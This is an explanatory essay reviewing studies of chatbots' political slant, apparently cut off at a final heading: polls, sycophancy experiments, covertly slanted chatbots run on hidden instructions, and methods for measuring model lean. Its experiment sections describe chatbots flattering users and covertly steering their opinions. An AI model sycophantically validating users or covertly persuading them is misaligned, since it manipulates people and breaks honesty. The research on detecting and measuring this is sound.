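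Polls on whether chatbots are neutral are hard to interpret. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports that in a June 2025 poll of 1,000 people, 39% said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is, and 26% were unsure. The "yes" option included the statement that everything depends on how people use the tool, so someone could choose it to mean that AI can be used for good or bad purposes, without having any view on whether ChatGPT's answers favour a party.

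For CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, researchers interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India and watched them use chatbots. Some worried about bias in chatbots and others thought chatbots less biased than other sources, but neither group knew much about how chatbots work. Many judged the news media harshly but forgave chatbots' mistakes. Participants tended to take links as a sign of accuracy and rarely clicked on them. They checked an answer mainly when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed, so a slant that suits a user's own views would seldom prompt a check.

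Part of the goodwill may come from a belief that machines are objective. Communication researchers call this the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that a computer has no bias because it has no feelings or interests. There is little evidence for it in conversations with today's chatbots. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers counted how often participants called a chatbot objective, unbiased or neutral when writing freely about it just after using it. Only 7% did so when the chatbot was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear, about the same as the 8% who did so when it wasn't. These figures leave out anyone who thought the chatbot was objective but didn't mention it.

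### Agreement taken for neutrality

People mistake chatbots that take their side for unbiased ones, which is the reverse of the hostile media effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss subjects such as gun control and abortion with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants stated their position and how certain they were of it beforehand. Those who got the agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while those who got the disagreeable one became less so. Yet people viewed the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

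Rathje and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot's validation made the conversation enjoyable, but the change in attitudes came from its one-sided presentation of facts. A user who recognizes the flattery may therefore still miss the one-sidedness that changes her attitudes.

People can recognise a sycophantic chatbot when asked the right question. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 SD more sycophantic than restrained ones, and uncritical agreement was one of the things they noticed. The conversations were about personal and moral matters, so political ones could differ. But the two results are compatible, because people can see that a chatbot agrees with their views and still not count this as bias, since they think those views are correct.

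Users who notice only the slant against their own side can end up less accurate than users who notice none. Suppose the tax credit would add 12,000 jobs, and a supporter of it asks two chatbots for an estimate. One gives 20,000 and the other 4,000. If she notices neither slant and averages the two figures, she gets 12,000. If she notices only the slant against the credit and corrects the 4,000 to 12,000, her average rises to 16,000. Her correction makes the average worse because the two slants would have cancelled out. If all the chatbots she used slanted against her side, noticing it would help.

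### Chatbots with a hidden side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how people respond to a chatbot with a strong, hidden slant. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly gave each of them a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers attached a hidden instruction to every message participants sent. It told the conservative chatbot to respond as "a radical right US Republican" without using words such as "Republican" or "conservative", and the liberal chatbot had a matching instruction. Participants knew only that they would be talking to AI language models.

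In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics. One was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which has stricter grounds for divorce, and the other with liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. Participants gave their opinion before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot. In the other task, they played a mayor who had to divide leftover money between four services, and the chatbot advised them on their first draft.

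The slanted chatbots moved people even when they argued against the participant's own party. These are the average changes in the mayors' budgets, in percentage points of the total:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

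In each group, about $8 of every $100 moved to the services the chatbot favoured. The shifts in education differed clearly from those after neutral advice in both groups, as did the shifts in veterans' services for the Democrats and in public safety for the Republicans. The other four shifts could be due to chance.

The results for the obscure topics were less consistent. On topics popular with conservatives, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot took, while Republicans moved measurably only with the liberal chatbot. On topics popular with liberals, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal chatbot raised it no more than the neutral one did. Support for these topics rose even among participants who learned about them from the neutral chatbot, which left the liberal chatbot little room to raise it further.

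Much of the slant was in what the chatbots emphasized. Fisher and colleagues used another AI model to classify the budget conversations and found no significant difference in the three chatbots' persuasion techniques. But the chatbots framed the choice differently. The conservative one wrote about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one wrote about a fairer society and its most vulnerable residents.

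In one conversation about multifamily zoning, which allows apartment buildings, a Republican participant told the conservative chatbot that they would probably support it because it gives people who can't afford to buy a home somewhere to rent. The chatbot conceded the point and added that opponents worry about overcrowding, traffic and property values. It responded to the next message in much the same way. The participant replied that the chatbot had made great points, and went from agreeing with such laws to strongly disagreeing with them.

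After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the AI models had seemed "biased in any way". Of the people who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", compared with 15% (17 of 111) of those who had used the neutral one. People could tell the difference to some extent, but nearly half of those with a slanted chatbot didn't notice the bias, even though the chatbot was playing a radical partisan. The question also didn't cover which side the chatbot favoured, so a "yes" doesn't show that the person could have corrected for the slant.

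Fisher and colleagues report that recognising the slant gave no protection, but their test could hardly have detected any. They added noticing to their calculation as a separate term:

opinion change = b₀ + b₁ × liberal chatbot + b₂ × conservative chatbot + b₃ × noticed

Here b₃ measures whether people who noticed the bias ended up further to the right or left than others, whichever chatbot they had. If noticing protects people, it keeps users of the conservative chatbot from moving right and users of the liberal chatbot from moving left. These effects run in opposite directions, so they largely cancel out in a single term. A better test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot. Asking about bias at the end is also a problem, because anyone the chatbot had persuaded by then agreed with it, and people tend to think a chatbot they agree with is unbiased.

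The study's more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI reduces the influence of a slanted chatbot, has the same weakness. About 40% of participants said they knew more about AI than most people. Among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, these participants moved further left than the others, but only on average across all three chatbots. The estimated effect of the slanted chatbots barely changed when the researchers accounted for AI knowledge. Fisher and colleagues call the result a hypothesis for further research.

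Other experiments are less encouraging. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Requarth also describes a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass at Stanford, in which a computer praised people for how they played a guessing game. Some knew the praise was unrelated to how well they played, because the experimenters had repeatedly told them so. They still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent than did people who got generic feedback. In newer experiments with slanted autocomplete suggestions, most users didn't notice any bias, yet their attitudes shifted.

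### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Fisher's participants had to discuss topics the researchers chose, and finished in about 15 minutes, whereas people usually choose their own topics and keep using the same chatbot for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert slant under conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Users could choose between two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

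After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with 1,422 people about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It opposed the policy if the user supported it and promoted it if the user didn't. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

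The chatbot's covert instruction was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, the chatbot was to leave the subject alone. A second AI model checked these insertions, and the platform removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

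Velez and colleagues picked a subject on which persuasion should be easy. Few Americans have settled views on basic income, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page to create more openings. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. It came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

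| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert chatbot's effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069 SD. The effect of the open conversation is about what earlier work would suggest. Large experiments published in 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues had shown that chatbots told to persuade can change political attitudes. In nine trials, chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 SD.

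Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by about 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.068 SD among them, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered many openings for the subject saw more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose chats had offered few, but their opinions shifted no further. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may have faded as well. It was 0.099 SD among people who had had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, although the researchers didn't assign people to that group at random.

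Covert users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale (0.12 SD). Since 40% of them never saw basic income mentioned, the average difference for those who did was probably closer to 0.2 SD. Their trust in the platform did not fall, and they used it as much as the others, but they were less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. They seem to have felt faintly uneasy without identifying the slant. The survey had no question about which way the chatbot slanted, and liking a chatbot a little less gives a user no basis for correcting what it told her about basic income.

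### Whether influential slant gives itself away

The field experiment can be read as reassuring, because slant strong enough to change minds in a conversation also tends to be strong enough to notice. The open conversation shifted opinions and raised ratings of bias about ten times as much as the covert arguments did. In both cases, ratings of bias rose roughly 3.5 times as much as opinions shifted. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and would risk losing users either way.

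The two ratios match partly by luck. The covert effect is so uncertain that the true ratio could be half as large or many times larger. Also, the control group for the open conversation chatted about their impressions of autumn, and almost any political conversation would feel biased by comparison. People who notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can still be persuaded, as the 21-point shift shows.

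An earlier experiment on the same platform fits the reassuring reading less well. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With a random half, it covertly argued that social media is good for mental health and didn't bring up any harms. With the others, it gave both sides. The covert version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times as much as the eight weeks on basic income and nearly half as much as the open conversation. The effect was still 0.10 SD three weeks later but had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

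This experiment is closer to how an ordinary user would encounter slant, because the slant was in the answer to the question participants asked. The effect came mainly from two statements about harm. For example, participants became less likely to believe that scientists consider social media harmful, but barely changed their minds about whether it helps people stay in touch. Their views shifted mainly on the side the chatbot had left out, as one would expect of people who don't allow for missing information. Velez and colleagues report no ratings of bias for this experiment, so it can't show whether participants noticed the slant, though Fisher's results suggest that many people wouldn't have.

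On the other reading, people miss mild slant, and its effects add up across many topics and users. If opinions on an issue follow a bell curve and the country is evenly split, a shift of 0.034 SD moves about 1.4% of people from one side to the other. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, though they estimate an effect of 1 percentage point and the true effect could easily be zero. Nobody has measured whether small effects on separate topics accumulate or fade before the next one arrives. The nine-week decline in the social media experiment suggests that they fade without repetition.

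The evidence is most reassuring about covert campaigns that push a subject into unrelated conversations. It is much less reassuring about slant in answers to political questions, where the user has already raised politics and the chatbot doesn't have to steer the conversation there. Such questions are a small but not negligible share of chatbot use. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting.

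Velez and colleagues list reasons their study could overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot. They studied one issue of low importance to most voters, and they expect covert persuasion to work less well on a polarised one. Paying participants and suggesting topics on the home page probably also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, the researchers slanted the chatbot only by instruction. Post-training can make a model more persuasive than an instruction does, and a chatbot that drew on slanted sources might also have larger effects. Participants had only about four weeks to build trust in the chatbot beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

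Users may also notice a covert campaign more easily than an unintended lean. The covert chatbot always argued against the user's own view, which is when people most readily suspect bias. An unintended lean goes the same way for everyone, so many users already agree with it and are likely to mistake it for neutrality. The campaign also kept returning to one policy, and a user might wonder why basic income had come up again, whereas a lean that runs through answers on taxes, policing and schools has no single recurring topic to raise suspicion.

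Finally, participants had used the chatbot for weeks before it began to argue about basic income, so they could compare its later answers with its earlier ones. Users of a commercial chatbot may never have seen it without its political lean. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch a covert campaign by repeatedly giving a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers become more political. This method would not detect a lean that was there from the start, because the answers would not change. Finding that lean requires a standard for what an unslanted answer looks like.

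## How the political lean of AI systems is measured

To correct for a chatbot's slant, a user needs to know which way it leans and how far. Several groups have published measurements, with differing results. In a Washington Post test of June 2026, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Researchers in Sweden who tested OpenAI's chat model that summer found that it mostly wrote balanced text. Whether either result helps a user depends on what the models had to do, how the researchers scored the output, and what they counted as neutral.

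### Political questionnaires

Researchers began by giving chatbots tests designed for people. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, a team from Munich and Hamburg concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. Many later studies used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale based on how strongly they agree with each of 62 statements.

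In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six came out left of centre on all three. On the Political Compass, their averages ran from −0.42 to −1.23, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The longest questionnaire had 1,540 items from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare the models with real voters. For each item, they calculated how far a model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match Democrats' answers, and how far to match Republicans'. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all items, and on 75–82% of the 293 items that divided the parties most. The same model will therefore show a bigger lean on a test made up of contested questions than on a broad one.

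Questionnaires also require chatbots to pick an answer, which users seldom ask them to do. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from Pew. The researchers told each chatbot to pick one of the listed answers, and repeated this up to five times if it declined. Most complied after a reminder or two. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused or said that it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. The two quizzes also gave different results for Grok. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

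Small changes to the test can also shift the score. Törnberg and Schimmel cite 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues showing that models' answers to political questionnaires depend on wording and framing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports Political Compass results for eight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, tested in 14 languages and 300 configurations. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly influenced their scores.

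Törnberg and Schimmel found that a model's measured lean also depends on who seems to be asking. They reran the 500 most partisan Pew items with one added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of items on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. The researchers also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models take an anonymous asker for an academic who expects left-leaning answers, so a questionnaire partly measures how far the models adjust their answers to suit that person. The 75% figure is weaker evidence of this than the shift in answers, because a model might attribute its own default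 answer to the asker. But because the answers shift with the asker's stated identity, a score from one anonymous prompt can't be the model's fixed position.

Some researchers have replaced quiz statements with real political decisions. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models predict votes and compared the predictions with how parties had voted in parliament. This method measures a model's lean relative to real parties, but it uses a task that few people give a chatbot, which is voting on a bill.

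### Ratings by ordinary readers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of answers and judged their slant, making about 180,000 judgments in all (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

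On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' judgment is stronger evidence, since the hostile media effect should have made them err towards seeing a slant to the right. Readers judged OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a perceived slant about four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises them as unbiased. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, indistinguishable from neutral.

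Reader ratings show which way AI systems lean and how they rank by slant, and the ratings are based on answers to the kind of question a user might ask. But readers can only rate the slant they notice, and almost half the people who used Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots noticed no bias.

Readers may also favor answers that sound neutral. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", and readers saw less slant in them and trusted them more. Hall acknowledges that an answer can be correct without seeming neutral, or the reverse.

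### The Washington Post test

A year later, the Post reused the same questions for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). It put them to the models behind the main chatbots and told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an AI model classify the repeated answers. That model agreed with the reporter on 98% of the answers, and the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions stayed about the same.

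OpenAI's model gave only the left-leaning side on 24 of 30 questions (80%). It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. DeepSeek's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers almost as often, although readers had found the company's earlier models neutral. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

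The most surprising result was that Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing platform Gab, used left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. In the Brookings test, Arya had been the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Another possible explanation is that Arya picks conservative answers from a list but argues differently when it has to write its own.

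OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this kind of objection by repeating the experiment and removing first the word limit, then the remaining instructions, and finally the questions about fringe positions. Questions stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

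| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning side only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics. One was not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" made the model more likely to argue one side, although the differences between such variants were within the margin of error.

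A model can mention both sides in every answer and still favour the left each time, so this result alone does not refute the Post's figure. The author therefore had two newer AI models rescore the answers for any preference between the sides. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left-wing positions overall. So even under the most favourable conditions, GPT-5.5 slants left in 16% or 73% of its answers, depending on whether the scoring counts missing arguments or mild preferences. The scoring models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also made the models being tested, but they mostly agreed with each other, and one matched 178 of 180 labels from the Post.

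### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

Many people ask chatbots to draft text and may never ask for an opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested models on such requests before Sweden's September 2026 election. They paired each of 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a news article, a speech or a LinkedIn post. Most of the proposals came from online guides that match voters with parties. Each pairing had a neutral version and versions that told the model to treat the proposal as a good or a bad idea. Six models wrote 148,302 texts in response to Swedish prompts in July and August 2026.

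Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into refusals and five grades of support. The researchers then calculated each model's position on each proposal from the neutral version:

position = (2a + b − d − 2e) / (a + b + c + d + e)

Here a is the number of texts that gave only arguments for the proposal, b the number mostly for it, c the number that were neutral, d the number mostly against it and e the number that gave only arguments against it. The result lies between −2 and +2. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 74 texts, with a = 11, b = 1, c = 25, d = 17 and e = 20. The result is (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20)/74 = −34/74, or −0.46.

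GPT wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9, and on 50 it wrote mainly texts that gave only arguments in favour. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, where it was more supportive than the others of deporting people for minor offences, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison.

Some of the 107 proposals came from the left and others from the right, so support for a proposal isn't the same as a lean. No model mainly opposed any of them. This must be partly due to the prompts, since even the neutral version of an essay on euro membership asked why Sweden *should* adopt the euro. A model that simply follows instructions will support that proposal and also its opposite, if asked for each.

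Two of the proposals show how to separate this agreeableness from a political lean. Introducing a third legal gender is liberal, and repealing the country's gender recognition law is conservative. Half the sum of a model's positions on the two proposals estimates how readily it supports whatever it has to write about, and half the difference estimates which side it favours.

| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the law | Agreeableness | Lean (+ liberal, − conservative) |
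|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | 0.73 | −1.19 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | 0.81 | +0.02 |

Grok is about as agreeable as the other five models but leans far to the conservative side, while they hardly lean at all on average. The two proposals aren't exact opposites, and they are among those on which the models differed most, so the −1.19 is weak evidence of Grok's lean in general. But someone who looked only at the proposal to repeal the law would have concluded that all the models were conservative.

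Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models' positions with the answers that the voting guides recorded for the eight parties in the Swedish parliament. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant, and Chalmers University of Technology announced in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models didn't benefit any single party.

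That announcement is a little too reassuring, because the distances depend on how strongly the parties answer as well as which side they take. The guides record each party's answer as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would be 1 point from a party that gave only mild answers and 2 points from a party that gave only emphatic ones, whichever side they were on. A neutral model is therefore closest to the party with the mildest answers, which may not be the party in the political middle. The researchers had also not yet finished checking the AI's sorting against human judgment. The findings about individual issues are more informative than the distances.

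### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. For example, one neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security and the economy, while a charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

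Another OpenAI model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, but they were less objective on charged prompts and least objective on charged liberal ones.

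When OpenAI applied the same scoring to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, which lowers the figure, but even if only one in twenty touched on politics, the rate among those would be below 0.2%. The gap between that and the Post's 80% must come largely from what people ask and what OpenAI's grader counts as bias. The test excludes answers that use web search.

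MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that monitors technology companies, disputed the claim that bias appears mainly with emotionally charged prompts. In one calmly worded prompt, it asked which party was more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown and required a one-word answer, which leaves even less room for balance than the Post's 30 words. A chatbot that blames the same party every time still shows a preference, but the exchange isn't much like an ordinary conversation.

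Anthropic uses *mirrored prompts*, pairs of requests that are identical except that the political side is reversed. One request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 such pairs, which covered 150 topics and included tasks from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether both answers in a pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A pair would score low if one side got three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

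| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude graded its own answers, which may have biased the results. In a check, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Claude was also tested with Anthropic's system prompt, which told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up.

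Mirrored prompts avoid much of the trouble with agreeableness, because a model that follows any instruction will do so for both sides. But they measure only what a model writes when the user has already picked a side. In the Swedish study, all six models followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal at least 83% of the time, yet they differed widely without such instructions. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks what to think of a policy.

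Neither company's headline score shows the direction of a slant, which is a bigger gap for someone trying to correct for it. An even-handedness score of 89% doesn't show which party got the worse essays. A bias score of 0.107 combines cases where the model amplified the slant of a liberal prompt, amplified the slant of a conservative prompt, or refused to answer. The companies can use such scores to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but a user can't tell from them which way to adjust.

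### Why the results differ

The results for OpenAI's models and for Grok, side by side, look like descriptions of different products:

| Test | What the models had to do | OpenAI | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Choose from fixed answers | Left | Moved right on one quiz, liberal on the other |
| Reader ratings, 2025 | Answer 30 policy questions | Furthest left | Second furthest left |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer the same questions in 30 words | Only the left's side in 80% of answers | More right-leaning than any other, but still left on balance |
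| Bruinsma and colleagues, summer 2026 | Write Swedish texts on 107 proposals | Mainly neutral on 77 | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Argue for each side on request | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |

Answer length probably explains much of the gap between the Post's results and the Swedish study's. The Swedish researchers allowed several hundred words, enough to present both sides. In the LessWrong rerun, removing the word limit alone lowered GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers by 18 points, and removing the other instructions lowered it by another 28.

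Scoring can't explain why the Post found more slant than the Swedish study, because the Post's test was more forgiving. An answer that argued overwhelmingly for a proposal but added one caveat counted as "mostly for" in the Swedish study, whereas the Post would have marked it as containing both sides. The Swedish figure is looser, though. A proposal counted as neutral for GPT if at least half the texts on it were neutral, so up to half could have been slanted.

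The measured lean also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that when an American study used a similar method, every model leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that Sweden is generally further left, for instance on taxes and welfare, so an answer that sounds left-wing in the United States may be close to the centre there. The questions also differ. The Post asked about the electoral college and single-payer health care, while the Swedish study asked about wolf hunting and the fast-food tax.

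Differences between versions may account for some of OpenAI's results, since the five tests didn't all use the same model. They can't account for Grok's, because the Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3. Both found it the most conservative of the mainstream models and differed only in where they put the centre. Gemini's results are also fairly consistent. It was the most balanced model or close to it in the reader ratings, the Post's test, Anthropic's test and, after GPT, the Swedish study. The ranking of OpenAI's models changes most with the method.

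### What counts as neutral

Even if researchers fully agreed on a method, they would still have to choose a neutral point from which to measure slant. In the tax credit example, with invented figures, the party behind the credit says it will create 20,000 jobs and the opposition says 2,000, so the midpoint is 11,000. The typical voter expects 15,000, and the best evidence points to 12,000. A chatbot that answers 13,000 favours the credit by 2,000 jobs when measured from the midpoint and by 1,000 when measured from the evidence, but it slants against the credit by 2,000 when measured from public opinion.

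People who see a consistent left lean often use public opinion as their standard. Schaul notes that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. These critics have a good deal of evidence. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a series of audits as showing a frequent left-liberal tilt across languages, datasets and set-ups. Both Democrats and Republicans see the tilt, and one of the Post's sharpest critics still found a weaker version of it in a rerun. But majorities can be wrong about facts, and their views differ between countries and change over time. The LessWrong author points out that Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with pride, so a model that kept giving the same evidence would have moved left on the scale.

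Anthropic's test and, roughly, the Post's measure whether a model treats both sides equally. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right, and Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. But someone still has to decide which views deserve equal treatment. Gemini gave both sides of the question about conquering territory for its resources, while no other model made a case for conquest, so the Post's scoring rated Gemini as the neutral one. The LessWrong author excluded the question because too few Republicans support conquest, which meant going back to public opinion to decide which sides count.

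Others argue that researchers are counting accuracy as slant. On climate change, vaccines and tariffs, a model that reports what most experts think will sound liberal in the United States. The LessWrong author, who considers this one of several causes of the lean, cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues. They took the kind of model that developers use to grade answers and trained it to prefer truthful statements, which alone gave it a modest left lean. The truth may more often favour the left on the topics they tested, or the true statements they trained on may themselves have been slanted. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026) goes further and rejects the political centre as a standard, because the two sides no longer share the same facts. It proposes judging a chatbot by whether its information is accurate and its sources are visible.

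The accuracy argument is strong when a question has a factual answer. It doesn't help much with the electoral college or the death penalty, where people can agree on every fact and still disagree. Hall told Schaul that people have to add their values to the facts to answer most political questions. A model that gives only the case against the death penalty is no more accurate than one that gives the cases for and against it.

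For a user who wants to correct her beliefs, the right standard for slant depends on the question. When she asks how many jobs the credit will create, she wants to end up near the true figure, so slant has to mean distance from the best evidence, even if that evidence favors one party. When she asks whether the credit is *fair*, there is no true figure, and equal treatment is the more sensible standard because it leaves the judgment to her. The published tests mix both kinds of question and report a single score.

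### What number a user could carry away

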